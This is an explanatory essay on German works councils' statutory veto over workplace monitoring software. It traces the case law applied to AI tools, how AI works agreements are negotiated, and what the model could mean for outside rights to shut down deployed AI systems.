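# Collective veto and shutdown rights over deployed AI, modelled on workplace codetermination

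## What codetermination is and what it would mean to switch off an AI system

Codetermination is the right of employees to take part, through elected representatives, in decisions their employer would otherwise make alone. Germany has one of the most developed forms. An employer there may not introduce software that can monitor staff until their elected representatives agree or a neutral panel decides in their place. If the employer goes ahead anyway, a labour court can order it to switch the software off. Much workplace AI can monitor staff, so the rule gives people who neither built nor bought an AI system a legal way to stop it. Whether a similar right could work outside the workplace, for example for patients or credit applicants, depends on how the German right works and what switching off an AI system involves.

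### Works councils and seats on the board

The German right belongs to the works council (*Betriebsrat*), which the employees of an establishment, such as a plant or an office, elect to represent them to the employer. The governing statute dates from 1972, and its current text is the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001). Employees can elect a council in any establishment that normally has at least five permanent employees with voting rights. Everyone aged 16 or over can vote, including workers on hire from another company for more than three months. Voting is by secret ballot, and regular elections take place every four years. Up to 20 voters elect one representative, while a plant with 8,000 elects 35. The Act excludes executive staff, meaning senior managers who, for instance, hire and dismiss on their own authority. An establishment has no council unless someone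 calls an election, and only about 9 percent of eligible establishments had one in 2019, according to the Bundesregierung's *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, a federal government bill to promote works councils.

A works council is legally distinct from a trade union, which has members, bargains over wages for whole sectors and may call strikes. The council represents every employee of one establishment, including those outside the union, and may not call a strike. Unions can nominate candidates for the council, and many council members belong to a union, but in a dispute with the employer the council has to use the procedures set by statute. Its bargaining power therefore depends heavily on how strong its statutory rights are.

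In English, "codetermination" also refers to employee seats on company boards. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, employee representatives fill half of its seats, but the chair has a second vote to break ties. If the two sides disagree on who should be chair, the shareholders' side can choose. Only coal and steel have full parity, under a compromise that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer negotiated in 1950/51. German History in Documents and Images' *Works Constitution Act* (1952) recounts that the compromise did not extend to other industries. Board seats rest on a separate statute, with a different electorate. An English text of that law, worker-participation.eu's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (2024), counts executive staff as employees.

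An employee on the supervisory board votes on who runs the company and on its largest decisions, but can be outvoted. A works council has no vote on strategy, but the employer cannot lawfully act on certain listed matters without its agreement. Only the works council's power resembles a right to shut down an AI system, so "codetermination" refers to that power from here on.

### From information to veto

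*Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) sorts participation rights by their effect on the employer's decision. Information rights let employee representatives learn of the decision. Consultation rights let them comment on it, but the employer may ignore what they say. Under codetermination, the employer cannot decide without their consent. Most European countries with statutory participation rights stop at consultation, and Germany is one of the main exceptions. The scale needs one more division because people use "veto" for two powers of very different strength.

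An information right requires the employer to tell the works council something, but the employer may then act as it likes. For example, an employer hiring a senior executive must notify the council in good time but need not do anything more.

A consultation right obliges the employer to hear the council before it acts. A German employer must give the works council its reasons before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council then has a week to object, or three days for a dismissal without notice. The employer can dismiss the person even if the council objects, but in certain cases the objection lets an employee who sues demand to stay in the job until the court has ruled. The Act places this rule under the heading "Co-determination in the case of dismissal", so its headings don't reliably show how strong a right is.

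A suspensive veto blocks a measure until another body overrides the refusal. In companies with more than twenty voting employees, for example, the works council must consent to the hiring of ordinary staff. It has a week to refuse in writing, and silence counts as consent. It can refuse on six grounds, such as that the hiring breaks a law or is likely to lead to existing employees losing their jobs without good reason. If the council refuses, the employer can ask the labour court to rule in the council's place. In urgent cases the new employee may start work before the court rules, but the employer must go to court within three days of the council disputing the urgency.

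An absolute veto is a refusal that no other body can override. For example, a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can defeat a draft resolution, and there is no appeal. German works councils have no such veto over hiring, monitoring technology, staff questionnaires or guidelines for selecting personnel, because in each case the statute names a court or a committee that can supply the missing consent. Employers can grant stronger rights by contract. At Deutsche Telekom, as Haipeter and colleagues describe, management and the group works council have negotiated agreements on new IT systems that include a veto right. Whether a negotiated veto is absolute depends on the agreement's rules for deadlock.

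*Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for personnel managers, calls codetermination "a veto right, not a consultation right", but adds that either side can take a deadlock to a conciliation committee whose decision binds both. The committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The right over monitoring software is therefore, strictly, a suspensive veto. It is still much stronger than the veto over hiring, because Section 87, which contains it, has no list of permitted grounds, no deadline after which silence becomes consent, and no provision for the employer to start provisionally in urgent cases. An employer that only has to consult can wait out the objections and get its way, whereas under Section 87 the system stays off until there is an agreement or a ruling.

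One AI system can fall under several of these rights at once. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers, a company that buys an AI-based performance management tool should expect to inform the works council, consult it on the effects on jobs and reach agreement with it on monitoring. The European Union's AI Act adds only a duty to inform workers' representatives before a high-risk system goes into use at work. The German rules may soon change. As of July 2026, the governing coalition wanted to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting codetermination, and expected employers' associations and unions to work out proposals.

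### How monitoring technology came into the Act

Eurofound (1998) traces the demand for legally binding employee representation in Germany to the middle of the nineteenth century and the first general statute to 1920. The Nazi regime abolished works councils. The Works Constitution Act of 1952 gave them a new legal basis but had no provision on monitoring technology. In May 1960 the Federal Labour Court found that the Act gave works councils no right of codetermination over the introduction of the *Produktograph*, a device that recorded the running of machines and therefore the work of their operators.

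The government's bill for a new Act, printed by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in early 1971, closed this gap. Its explanatory notes describe number 6 in the list of codetermination rights as new and justify it in half a sentence, on the ground that monitoring devices intrude deeply into employees' personal sphere. The justification does not mention job losses or accidents. The bill also required the employer and works council to protect the free development of each employee's personality, and the government observed that many workers in large firms felt like mere objects. The bill had its second and third readings on 10 November 1971, in the Bundestag's *150. Sitzung* (1971), together with a rival bill from the opposition Christian Democrats. The Act came into force in January 1972.

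Section 87(1) no. 6 applies when an employer introduces or uses "technical devices designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform. The 1971 notes referred to devices with that purpose. The courts later settled on the suitability test, which covers any system objectively able to monitor employees, and lawyers at the firm Luther complain that practically every piece of software now qualifies. Parliament added artificial intelligence to other sections of the Act in 2021 but left number 6 unchanged, so a provision written in response to a dispute over machine recorders also governs language models.

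The right is also limited because it exists to protect employees from being watched. If an AI system endangers customers or the public without monitoring any employee, number 6 does not apply, however serious the danger.

### Four things that "shutdown" can mean

Suppose an insurance company wants software that scores its call-centre staff. A software firm sells the product to dozens of insurers, and the product works by sending call transcripts to a large language model that a third company runs on its own servers. The insurer is usually called a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system. The other two companies are called providers: the software firm provides the finished system, and the third company provides the model inside it. A demand to shut the system down could be directed at any of the three.

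The mildest version is to refuse deployment before the insurer has switched the software on, which keeps things as they are. A works council can do this by withholding consent, and Covington notes that a court can issue a preliminary injunction against a rollout until the employer has completed the codetermination procedure.

Suspending use at one deployer is harder because the call centre may already depend on the software. According to Covington's overview, a court can also halt a system that is already running until the parties have gone through the procedure. An employer may face the claim even if it installed the software before its employees had elected a works council. The order binds only this insurer, so other insurers can go on scoring their staff.

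Withdrawing the product from the market is directed at the software firm. European product law distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops further supply, from a recall, which also covers the copies that customers already have. A withdrawal alone would leave the software running in every call centre that had bought it. A works council at an insurer cannot demand either one, because it has rights only against its own employer.

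The last possibility is to stop the model at its provider. This would disable the scoring software and every other product that relies on the same model, most of which have no connection to call centres. It is the most drastic of the four options, but if the provider has published the model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), anyone who has downloaded them can keep running a copy.

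German codetermination provides for the first two acts but not the last two. Discussions of an external shutdown authority, a legal power for someone other than the provider or deployer to have a system stopped or withdrawn, often concern the last two. Success with the first two is only weak evidence about the last two, because each act burdens more people than the one before it.

### A power from outside and an operator's own off switch

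Every operator of an AI system can already turn it off. Giving an outside body that power matters mainly because the body has different interests. An insurer that switches off its scoring software loses what it paid and whatever the software was saving, while much of the harm from leaving it on falls on the staff. A works council represents the staff, who bear that harm but little of the financial loss, so it can reasonably reach a different decision from the same evidence.

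Control over the restart also matters. An employer that pauses a system voluntarily can resume the next morning without giving a reason. When the law requires the works council's consent, the employer needs an agreement or a ruling before it can resume, and the council can negotiate for changes, such as a ban on using the system's scores in appraisals. In practice, councils use this right more often to set conditions than to keep a system off permanently.

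An outside holder also has weaknesses that an operator does not. It usually knows less about the system. Brenscheidt points out that works councils depend on what the employer chooses to disclose, often a high-level description, and that even the employer may not understand how a proprietary tool reaches its results. The holder may also use the power for other ends. Luther's lawyers accuse some councils of obstructing software merely to exercise their rights. These lawyers write for employers, and negotiators ordinarily refuse one thing to gain another. Still, any veto carries this risk if its holder does not have to give reasons. The council also depends on the company to carry out a shutdown. It can refuse consent and go to court, but it cannot turn the system off itself.

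### Five tests for a shutdown right

A right of this kind can fail in several ways, and strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another. The most obvious failure is being too slow. Stopping a system after it has done harm is of little use, and a tool approved only once it is obsolete has in effect been banned. Brenscheidt expects particular AI tools to be replaced within 18 months, so a year of negotiation could use up most of a tool's working life. A procedure that halts a system quickly may still be slow to release it.

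The holders must also be independent of the party they check. Works council members are paid by the company whose plans they may have to block. The Act protects them, for example by requiring the council's consent before the employer can dismiss a member without notice. Legal protection does not rule out capture, in which people come to serve the party they are meant to check.

Independent holders still have to be able to judge the system. Someone who cannot tell a harmless update from a new surveillance function will tend to approve everything or refuse everything. When a works council has to assess AI, the Act therefore treats an outside expert as necessary, so the employer cannot dispute the need for one.

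A shutdown order can reach anything from one office to every copy of a model. A wider reach is not always better. An order that covers a single insurer may be too narrow to prevent a harm but easy to justify, whereas an order against a model provider affects customers who have had no chance to be heard.

Enforcement depends on what happens when the company ignores the order. If an employer keeps a new employee in the job despite a final court order, the Act caps the fine at 250 euros a day, which a large company would hardly notice. That cap applies only to the rules on hiring, but any penalty deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by disobeying. The law can also take away the benefit of disobeying. Covington gives the example of a court finding that employees did not have to follow instructions based on an AI system that the employer had introduced without consent.

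## Which systems fall under the right

The reach of the right over monitoring technology depends on the word "designed" (*bestimmt*) in number 6 of Section 87(1). A teaching case from the Ruhr-Universität Bochum contrasts two readings of the word. On the subjective reading, the right covers a device only if the employer intends to monitor people with it. On the objective reading, called the suitability test, it is enough that the employer could. Few employers buy an AI system to spy on staff, but many AI systems keep records that would let them do so. The choice of reading therefore determines how much workplace AI a works council can block. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), Germany's highest court for employment disputes, chose the objective reading in 1975 and has extended it ever since.

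### From machine recorders to computers

The 1975 case concerned the Produktograph, the machine recorder over which the court had denied works councils a say in 1960. Schwarz (1982), in *Arbeitnehmerüberwachung und Mitbestimmung*, a book on this one provision, explains why such devices are a hard case. A factory needs to know how heavily it uses its machines to calculate costs and plan production, and it doesn't need to check on anyone to do so. But the figures partly depend on how the operators work, so a manager can also use them to monitor the operators. On 9 September 1975 the court held that a device's technical suitability for monitoring is enough in principle for the right to apply, but added that the device must make monitoring possible "immediately and currently". Courts repeated this phrase for years, and Schwarz questioned whether it was necessary or workable. The definition the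 court applied in 2024 no longer contains it.

Schwarz counted one court decision on monitoring devices in the two decades of the old Act and about fifty in the first ten years of the new one.

Computers raised a further problem because, unlike a time clock or a camera, they often only process information that people have typed in. On 6 December 1983, in a case about display-screen workstations, the court held that a workstation falls under the right when its programs record how the user works, for whatever purpose. Its decision of 14 September 1984 concerned service technicians who reported on their customer visits by hand and whose employer had a computer evaluate the reports. The court treated the evaluation as monitoring, even though no machine had observed the technicians, because the program turned the entries into statements about individual people's work. In answers printed by the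 Bundestag, the federal government called the 1984 ruling trend-setting for personnel information systems. It also linked the ruling to the Federal Constitutional Court's census judgment of December 1983, which had recognised a right to control the use of one's own personal data.

The 1984 step matters most for AI, since many AI tools analyse data that another system or a person has already collected. Two rulings from 1986 show how far it soon reached. In one, the court gave works councils a say over a personnel system that reported each employee's sick days and unexcused absences (Krause 2012, *Mitbestimmung in sozialen Angelegenheiten II*). The other extended that say to the logging of employees' telephone calls (Haufe, *Mitbestimmung bei Telefondatenerfassung*).

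### A Facebook page, a spreadsheet and headsets

The next major case concerned monitoring by members of the public. A Red Cross blood donation service with five transfusion centres had opened a Facebook page where visitors could post comments, without involving the group works council, which represents employees across a corporate group. According to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Facebook-Seite eines Arbeitgebers unterliegt nicht der Mitbestimmung*, the council demanded that the employer switch the page off. The Landesarbeitsgericht Düsseldorf (2015), the regional appeal court, rejected the demand. The Federal Labour Court partly reversed this decision on 13 December 2016. According to the headnote of the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016), a page counts as a monitoring device if visitors can post on it about employees' behaviour or performance.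 The council's right applied to the visitor-posts function, so the employer could keep a page without that function. This limit matters for software with many functions, because a council may be able to block one feature but have no say over the rest.

Two years later, an employer that had recorded attendance by hand moved the records into Microsoft Excel. The works council won an order against this in two lower courts, and the employer sought leave to appeal. It asked whether the right covers everyday standard software that merely makes simple addition easier, or whether trivial uses are exempt. The Bundesarbeitsgericht refused leave in its *Beschluss vom 23. Oktober 2018* (2018) because it considered the answer obvious. It had already held in 2012 that the right covers personnel management with SAP, which is also a standard product. The court reasoned that a threshold would defeat the purpose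 of the right, since data in any digital personnel system remain available for later processing, which can be used for monitoring.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024) concerned a clothing retailer that gave about 34 headsets to a branch with more than 200 employees. Everyone wearing a headset could hear all the other wearers. The system could not record speech, but it sent each headset's connection times to a web portal that IT staff in Dublin could read.

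The judges assessed the two functions separately and found that the portal data did not trigger the right. Employees took headsets at random from a pool and nobody recorded who had which, so the data did not identify individual employees. A supervisor might see an employee pick up a headset and learn its identification data, but the judges considered this possibility too theoretical to trigger the right.

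The live audio did trigger the right. Managers could listen in at any time and recognise a speaker by voice, by what was said or by using the shift roster. Employees could not escape this by taking off the headset or turning down the volume, because that too might suggest that they were not working properly. The judges held that this constant pressure amounts to monitoring even if nothing is stored.

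The works council that brought the case still lost. The retailer had introduced the headsets in all its branches, staff in Dublin maintained them centrally, and the branch had no IT department of its own. The right therefore belonged to the company-wide works council, which had already agreed to the headsets in 2021. The right shifts to a company-wide council only if there is an objective need for a single rule; an employer's wish for a uniform solution or lower costs is not enough. A company that runs an AI system for all its sites from one central installation could often show such a need, which would leave the employees closest to the system without a veto of their own.

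### Where the test stops

The suitability test is broad, but the technology must carry out at least part of the monitoring itself. In the Google Maps case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2013) denied the works council a say when an employer used the route planner to check an employee's mileage claims. A person had entered the addresses and compared the distances, and the planner collected no information about the employee.

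The information must also be traceable to an identifiable person. Data about a group count only if the pressure on the group passes through to its members. Krause cites a 1994 ruling on this point, which according to the headset decision concerned teams of six to eight people on group piecework. In a team that small, a poor result quickly becomes an issue between colleagues. Average figures for a department of 200 would normally not count.

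Finally, the information has to concern behaviour or performance. In a ruling of 22 October 1986, reproduced by the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2010), the German computer science society, the court held that an employer may store details such as schooling and marital status without infringing the right, because they reveal nothing about how someone works. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017) concerns an employer that used computers to compare the names of its staff with the lists drawn up under the European Union's anti-terror regulations. A match could have cost an employee their wages, since the regulations forbid giving money to people on the lists, but the judges found no right of codetermination under number 6 because appearing on a list is not workplace behaviour.

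The works council's right still applies when an employer leaves the monitoring to another company. Krause cites a 2004 ruling on an employer that told its employees to use a customer's fingerprint scanner while working on the customer's premises. Their works council had a say even though the employer did not own the scanner. Storing the data on an AI company's servers therefore does not by itself exempt an employer.

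### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court applied these rules to generative AI. Schulke and Papke, writing from the employer's side in *Germany*, call this the first decision on the issue.

The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, wanted its staff to try generative AI and published guidelines for this on its intranet. According to the law firm Loschelder (2024), use was voluntary, and employees accessed the tools in a web browser with private accounts. They paid for these accounts themselves (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council asked the court for a temporary injunction to prohibit the workforce from using ChatGPT and other AI, and to stop the employer from publishing the related information on the intranet. According to a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the council argued that the employer had grossly violated the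 council's rights.

The court rejected the application. Employment Law Worldview, a law firm's blog, lists the three rights in Section 87(1) that the court considered: number 1, on order and conduct in the establishment; number 6, on monitoring; and number 7, on health and safety. Number 1 has never covered instructions on how employees do the work itself. One of Krause's examples is an order to put first names on business letters, which an employer may give alone. Guidelines on using a chatbot for work tasks are instructions of the same kind.

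Three facts decided the case on number 6: employees used ChatGPT voluntarily, only through the browser, and with private accounts. The employer had installed nothing and could not see who had asked ChatGPT what. OpenAI may well have stored the conversations, but the employer could not access them and so could not use them to pressure anyone. A browser can also log the sites an employee visits, but a group-wide works agreement already covered browsers, so employee representatives had exercised their right on that point.

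Of the three facts, the private accounts matter most, because they alone kept the records from the employer. Voluntary use cannot be decisive, since most employees in the headset case were also free to leave the device in its charging station, and the Federal Labour Court still found, six months after the Hamburg decision, that the right applied. Nor can browser access, since the blood donation service's Facebook page ran on another company's servers and people could open it in a browser. A company account removes the protection that private accounts gave. If the employer buys licences and assigns one to each employee, an administrator can often see who uses the tool and how much, and sometimes what they type. The Hamburg decision gives an employer little support in that situation. It also comes from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, so other courts need not follow it.

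The result gives employers an incentive to send staff to private accounts, because buying a business licence gives the works council a veto. But a company that relies on private accounts gives up the contractual safeguards that a business licence offers for confidential data, and it loses most of its control over what staff upload.

The Hamburg reasoning may also matter in public offices, whose staff councils fall under separate statutes. Schwarz noted that the federal statute contained a largely identical rule on monitoring devices. Zöllner (2024) cites the Hamburg decision in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, a study of universities and research institutes. Zöllner reports that some observers want parliament to add provisions on AI to the federal staff council statute, which has none.

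### Three AI systems under the test

Suppose an engineering firm gives its staff an AI assistant. Employees sign in with their company logins, and the system stores each question with a name and a time. The software collects these data automatically, and they can be traced to individuals and show when they work and what they need help with. The firm therefore needs the works council's consent to use the assistant, even if it never intends to look at the data, because intentions are irrelevant under the suitability test. Shared, anonymous logins might exclude the usage statistics from the right, as the headset pool did in the retail case. They might not exclude the stored questions, because an employee's projects and writing style can be as identifiable as a voice.

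If the firm instead tolerates employees using a chatbot through private accounts, the situation is close to the Hamburg facts and the firm needs no consent under number 6. It could later need consent even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, if the firm has staff upload their conversations to a company database that sorts them by author, the database is a monitoring device under the 1984 ruling, even though the employees supplied the material themselves.

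A supermarket chain's forecasting model predicts tomorrow's demand for bread from past sales, the weather and the calendar, and uses no data about employees. The works council therefore has no say over it under number 6, even if the chain relies on the forecasts to cut shifts. Under number 2 of the same section, which covers the distribution of working hours, the council could negotiate over the shift plan but not over the model behind it.

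The forecasting model can also fall under the right by accident. The council gains a veto if the sales data show which cashier served each customer and the software analyses the data by cashier. Deleting the cashier numbers may not change the quality of the forecasts, but it removes the veto.

### Monitoring and danger are different things

The right therefore depends on a system's capacity to monitor staff, not on the harm it can do. An attendance spreadsheet needs consent, but software that recommends drug doses to a hospital's doctors does not, provided that it keeps no record of which doctor used it, even though a wrong recommendation could kill a patient.

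Good safety practice can bring a system under the right. After an accident, investigators want to know who entered what, which warning appeared and who overrode it. A log of these details also records employees' behaviour, so the hospital needs the works council's consent to use a system that keeps one. A version without a log is harder to investigate and may fall outside the right. The council can agree to the log on condition that only accident investigators may read it, and it has good reason to offer such terms. But the law gives the council a say over the log because it exposes doctors to supervision, whether or not the system endangers patients.

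Some hazardous AI falls under the right because it happens to record its users. The works council can then withhold consent to a dangerous system, but only through a power meant to protect privacy. If its real concern is that the model is unreliable for customers, it has to pursue that concern through a privacy objection. The employer can then remove the personal data, which meets the only objection available under number 6, and put the unreliable model into use.

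People outside the workforce have no standing, even when the courts recognise that a system affects them. In the telephone case of 1986, the court acknowledged in its headnote that a log of dialled numbers can contain personal data about the people called, but only the employees' representatives had a say over the log.

Other provisions of the Act fill part of the gap. A legal opinion for AlgorithmWatch (2020), a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, examines automated personnel management under number 6 and under the rules on health protection, staff questionnaires and selection guidelines. A hiring algorithm may therefore need consent as a selection guideline even if it monitors no one at work. But all of these rights belong to the workforce, and none depends on how dangerous a system is to the public.

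### The dispute over the broad test

The best argument for the suitability test is that a test based on the employer's intention would be nearly impossible to enforce. A works council would have to prove what managers were thinking when they bought the software, and a manager could defeat the claim by naming another purpose. Employers nearly always have a genuine one, as the factory with the machine recorder did when it wanted to plan its production.

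The way a system is used can also change after purchase. A company may store the AI assistant's logs to check the provider's invoices, and two years later a new manager may use them to rank the staff. The employees might notice nothing, since no new device has been installed. The Federal Labour Court stresses that people often cannot perceive technical data collection and usually cannot avoid it. Krause describes the right's purpose as preventive because a right that began only with the misuse would come too late for the employees.

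Employers reply that the test no longer matches the wording of the Act, since spreadsheet programs, for example, are not designed to monitor people. In a statement for a Bundestag committee, Bitkom (2023), the association of Germany's digital industry, proposed returning the provision to what it regards as its real purpose by limiting the right to the actual use of data to monitor behaviour or performance. Bitkom also opposed any special rule for AI, arguing that the existing rights cover it sufficiently.

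These two positions are hard to reconcile, because number 6 is the existing right that covers most workplace AI, and Bitkom wants to narrow it. Counting only actual monitoring would reduce the number of cases covered. It would also, in practice, turn a right to refuse deployment into a right to complain about misuse, because a works council would first have to find out that monitoring was taking place, usually from data that the employer holds.

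The employers' complaint about the volume of cases is more convincing, because a works council that must approve every trivial program has less time for the AI system that scores employees. A framework agreement can remedy this without a change in the law. The retailer in the headset case had signed one on IT systems with its company-wide council in 2018, and each new system needed only an annex. Such an agreement can deal quickly with harmless software and keep close examination for the rest. Unlike a statutory threshold, it depends on the two sides trusting each other enough to sign it.

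A Bundestag bill from the 1980s would instead have widened the right by giving works councils codetermination over new technical equipment and processes, including those that could not monitor anyone.

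## How consent is negotiated and who decides when it is refused

Under the Act, negotiations over the works council's consent begin with a duty to inform, and a committee rules if talks fail. The Act leaves most of what happens in between to employers and works councils, many of which have written their own rules for it.

### From the first notice to a signed agreement

Section 90 of the Act, which mentions AI by name, requires the employer to inform the works council while it is still planning to introduce a tool. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel et al., 2026), a guide published by the digital association Bitkom, the employer must explain how the tool works and what effects it will have, and then discuss the plan with the council. It must hand over existing documents but need not write new ones. A company that has bought a finished AI product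 may have little to hand over beyond the provider's description.

Many companies therefore fill in a standard fact sheet (*Steckbrief*) for each new system. The version that Gehrmann and colleagues propose covers the system's purpose, how it works, the data it processes or learned from, its expected effects and a provisional risk class. Grasy's version, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a handbook for works councils published by the metalworkers' union IG Metall, is more demanding. It has separate questions on the system's design, training and use, and on the feedback through which it may change itself. An employer that buys a finished system can skip the questions on training. The employer also states whether it could monitor staff with the system and, separately, whether it intends to. Under the suitability test, the first answer determines whether the council has a right at all, and the council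 can use the second to judge how much there is to bargain about.

The Act obliges both sides to negotiate with a serious will to agree. At the insurer that wants to score its call-centre staff, they would probably argue about who may see the scores and whether a low score can have consequences for the employee. They usually conclude a works agreement, which both sides sign and which applies directly to the employees. They can also make a less formal arrangement that binds only the employer and the council. Gehrmann and colleagues note that employers tend to like this option because the council can let a small committee handle it, whereas a committee may not conclude works agreements.

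Councils may overlook that a promise in a works agreement may not protect employees in court. Suppose the insurer agrees not to use the scores against anyone, then dismisses an employee over them. The Federal Labour Court decided in June 2023 that such a breach does not by itself stop a court from considering the scores as evidence, and that employer and council cannot validly agree otherwise. Only a breach of data protection law may lead a court to exclude them. The council therefore has to make sure the employer keeps the agreement, since a later trial may not undo the damage.

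Under Section 87, silence does not count as consent. Informal approval from the works council's chair is not enough either, because the council decides by a vote of its members. Grasy lists the absence of a deadline for consent among the essentials of a good procedure, but proposes giving the council four weeks to tell the employer whether it needs more information. Consent itself requires a complete fact sheet with both signatures. The four-week deadline makes the council start work on time without treating a delay as consent.

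Consent is also hard to take back. Either side can cancel a works agreement, normally with three months' notice. But on matters that the conciliation committee can decide, the old terms stay in force under the Act until new ones replace them. An employer therefore cannot escape the restrictions by giving notice, and a council cannot switch a system off that way, because the permission to run it continues too. A council that wants a later chance to refuse has to write it into the agreement at the start, for example as a permission that ends on a fixed date with no continuing effect.

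### Which council has to agree

A large company can have councils in each establishment, for the company as a whole and for the corporate group. As the headset case showed, the right passes from the local council to a higher one only where there is an objective need for a single rule. Many companies still try to negotiate as much as possible at the top to save effort, a practice Grasy calls legally problematic. Local councils can, however, delegate a matter to a higher council, with or without the power to make the final decision.

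On 8 March 2022 the Federal Labour Court had already applied this test to Microsoft Office 365. The works council of one establishment claimed the right of codetermination, but the court gave it to the company-wide council because the employer wanted to run the package as a single system for all sites. A central administration could use that system to monitor employees at every site, which a local agreement could hardly have limited.

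One negotiation then replaces dozens, which suits the employer and saves the councils work, but it disadvantages sites with objections of their own. Each establishment sends delegates to the company-wide council, and their votes are weighted by the number of employees they represent. Head office, where nobody takes calls, may therefore outvote the call centre whose staff the software scores.

### A right to refuse but not to demand

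On most matters in Section 87, the works council can take the initiative and press for a rule the employer does not want. But on 28 November 1989 the Federal Labour Court held that a council cannot use number 6 to make an employer introduce a monitoring device. The court saw the right as a defence against technical intrusion, a purpose that demanding a device does not serve.

Critics of this reasoning point mainly to electronic time clocks, which employees may want as proof of their overtime. In 2021 the regional labour court in Hamm departed from the 1989 ruling and allowed a council to press for electronic time recording. The Federal Labour Court overturned that decision in September 2022, but on a different ground. It held that employers already have a statutory duty to record working time, so the council had nothing left to demand on that point.

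For AI, the restriction means that a council can use number 6 to object to records but not to require them. The hospital's council could block the log of who used the dosing software, but it could not require a log if the hospital did not want one.

### Consent to a system that keeps changing

The statutory procedure works best for a machine that stays the same after approval. AI software may receive a new model in an update, and employees find new uses for it. Grasy expects new uses even when the software doesn't change, because instructions to staff limit what people do with a chatbot more than technical barriers do. Renegotiating every update would leave a council no time for other work, but if it approved a system permanently, it would soon be responsible for software or uses it had never examined.

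The common answer is a framework agreement like the one the retailer in the headset case had signed. Gehrmann and colleagues stress that such a framework is voluntary for both sides, because it isn't tied to a particular system and the council's enforceable right covers only particular systems. Such rules are still becoming more common. Surveys cited in Ranft and Wannöffel's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) found that the share of companies whose IT rules also cover AI rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share with separate AI rules rose from 2 to 13 percent.

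Many frameworks sort systems by risk. In the traffic-light scheme that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, the employer only has to inform the council before introducing a green system. A yellow system needs clearance from a special AI committee, and a red one needs approval from the company-wide council. Classification is the most important decision in this scheme, because the employer proposes the class in the fact sheet and a green label removes the need for any further consent. A council may consent in advance to a clearly described group of systems, but the Federal Labour Court does not allow it to give away the substance of its right.

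The kind of risk used to define the classes also matters. One method in Grasy's handbook borrows the European Union AI Act's list of high-risk uses at work, such as selecting applicants or evaluating performance. Grasy concedes that this leaves many systems outside the agreement. An ordinary writing assistant, for example, may not be on the list, although it can store everything an employee types. Grasy therefore combines the list with a checklist of 28 AI functions and adds a clause under which the works council's view prevails if the two sides disagree about whether something is AI. Grasy acknowledges that few employers are likely to sign that clause, since it requires them to accept the council as technically competent.

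Both handbooks exempt small updates, and Gehrmann and colleagues give bug fixes as an example. Under Grasy's wording, consent counts as given if a change does not affect the kind or amount of employee data the system processes, and the council can ask for the version number to check later. This test is easy to apply, but it can miss the most important changes. If the provider of the call-centre software replaces its model with a stricter one, the system still reads the same transcripts and produces one score per call, but employees' scores may drop overnight. A different clause has to cover this. Grasy suggests regular reviews, at intervals that depend on the risk, and a right for either side to demand an extra review after an incident or suspected misuse.

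The two handbooks disagree most about AI functions that arrive inside software the company already uses. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that the council should negotiate over the platform as a whole, and that an AI component added to it usually needs no separate consent. That is reasonable for a function that improves spelling, but much less convincing for an assistant that records each employee's questions, since the council did not review those records when it approved the platform. Under Grasy's exemption, the assistant would need consent because it adds a new kind of employee data.

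### A second consent after the pilot

Some effects of an AI system appear only once people work with it, so both handbooks recommend a trial. Under Grasy's proposed wording, the council decides twice. It first approves a pilot with a fixed end date and a limited number of users. The employer and council agree beforehand how they will measure the effects on staff, costs, work processes and employee protection. Afterwards the employer presents an evaluation and deletes the employees' personal data from the trial, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. The employer then needs the council's final consent before regular operation begins. Grasy offers these texts as suggestions to adapt and warns councils against copying them unchecked.

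The second consent keeps the council's agreement to a pilot from being treated as agreement to the finished system. It also lets the employer start sooner, because Grasy would accept a shorter fact sheet for the pilot if the employer promises not to discipline anyone based on data from it. The council can then decide on the finished system using evidence that no fact sheet could have provided.

A pilot still changes the bargaining position, because by its end the company has paid for the software, trained people and perhaps rearranged their work, so it would lose more from a refusal than at the beginning. The clause helps only if the council is prepared to use it at that point. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a looser version, in which the council tolerates a system for a limited time while a joint group of experts gathers experience. They add that for high-risk systems, the two sides can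 agree to start regular operation only after a successful test. Much then depends on who decides whether the test succeeded, which under Grasy's clause is the council.

Ranft and Wannöffel, who work at a joint office of the Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, put more weight on continuous discussion. They reason that nobody can follow how a large neural network reaches a given result, so a council gains more from staying involved while the system is in use than from trying to inspect it. Their model agreement provides for a permanent AI commission, and the employer and council work towards their own text in a series of workshops. They developed the method with three companies, including a foundry and a machine builder, and designed it for councils with little time.

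A model built on dialogue depends on goodwill, though. In the cited surveys, management and the council cooperated over AI in about half of the establishments. In the other half, management did not regularly involve the council, and the two sides disagreed more about pilots, data protection and performance monitoring. The model is hardest to introduce in these less cooperative establishments, and the enforceable right matters most there.

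### Deutsche Telekom's AI manifesto

Deutsche Telekom is the best-documented case of a company turning one-off negotiations into a permanent procedure. In October 2022, its management and group works council signed an "AI Manifesto" for the whole group. Haipeter and colleagues report that under the manifesto, only humans may make personnel decisions with legal effects on an employee, and the company may not use AI that analyses or influences employees' emotions. Anyone personally affected by a machine's conclusion can ask for a review.

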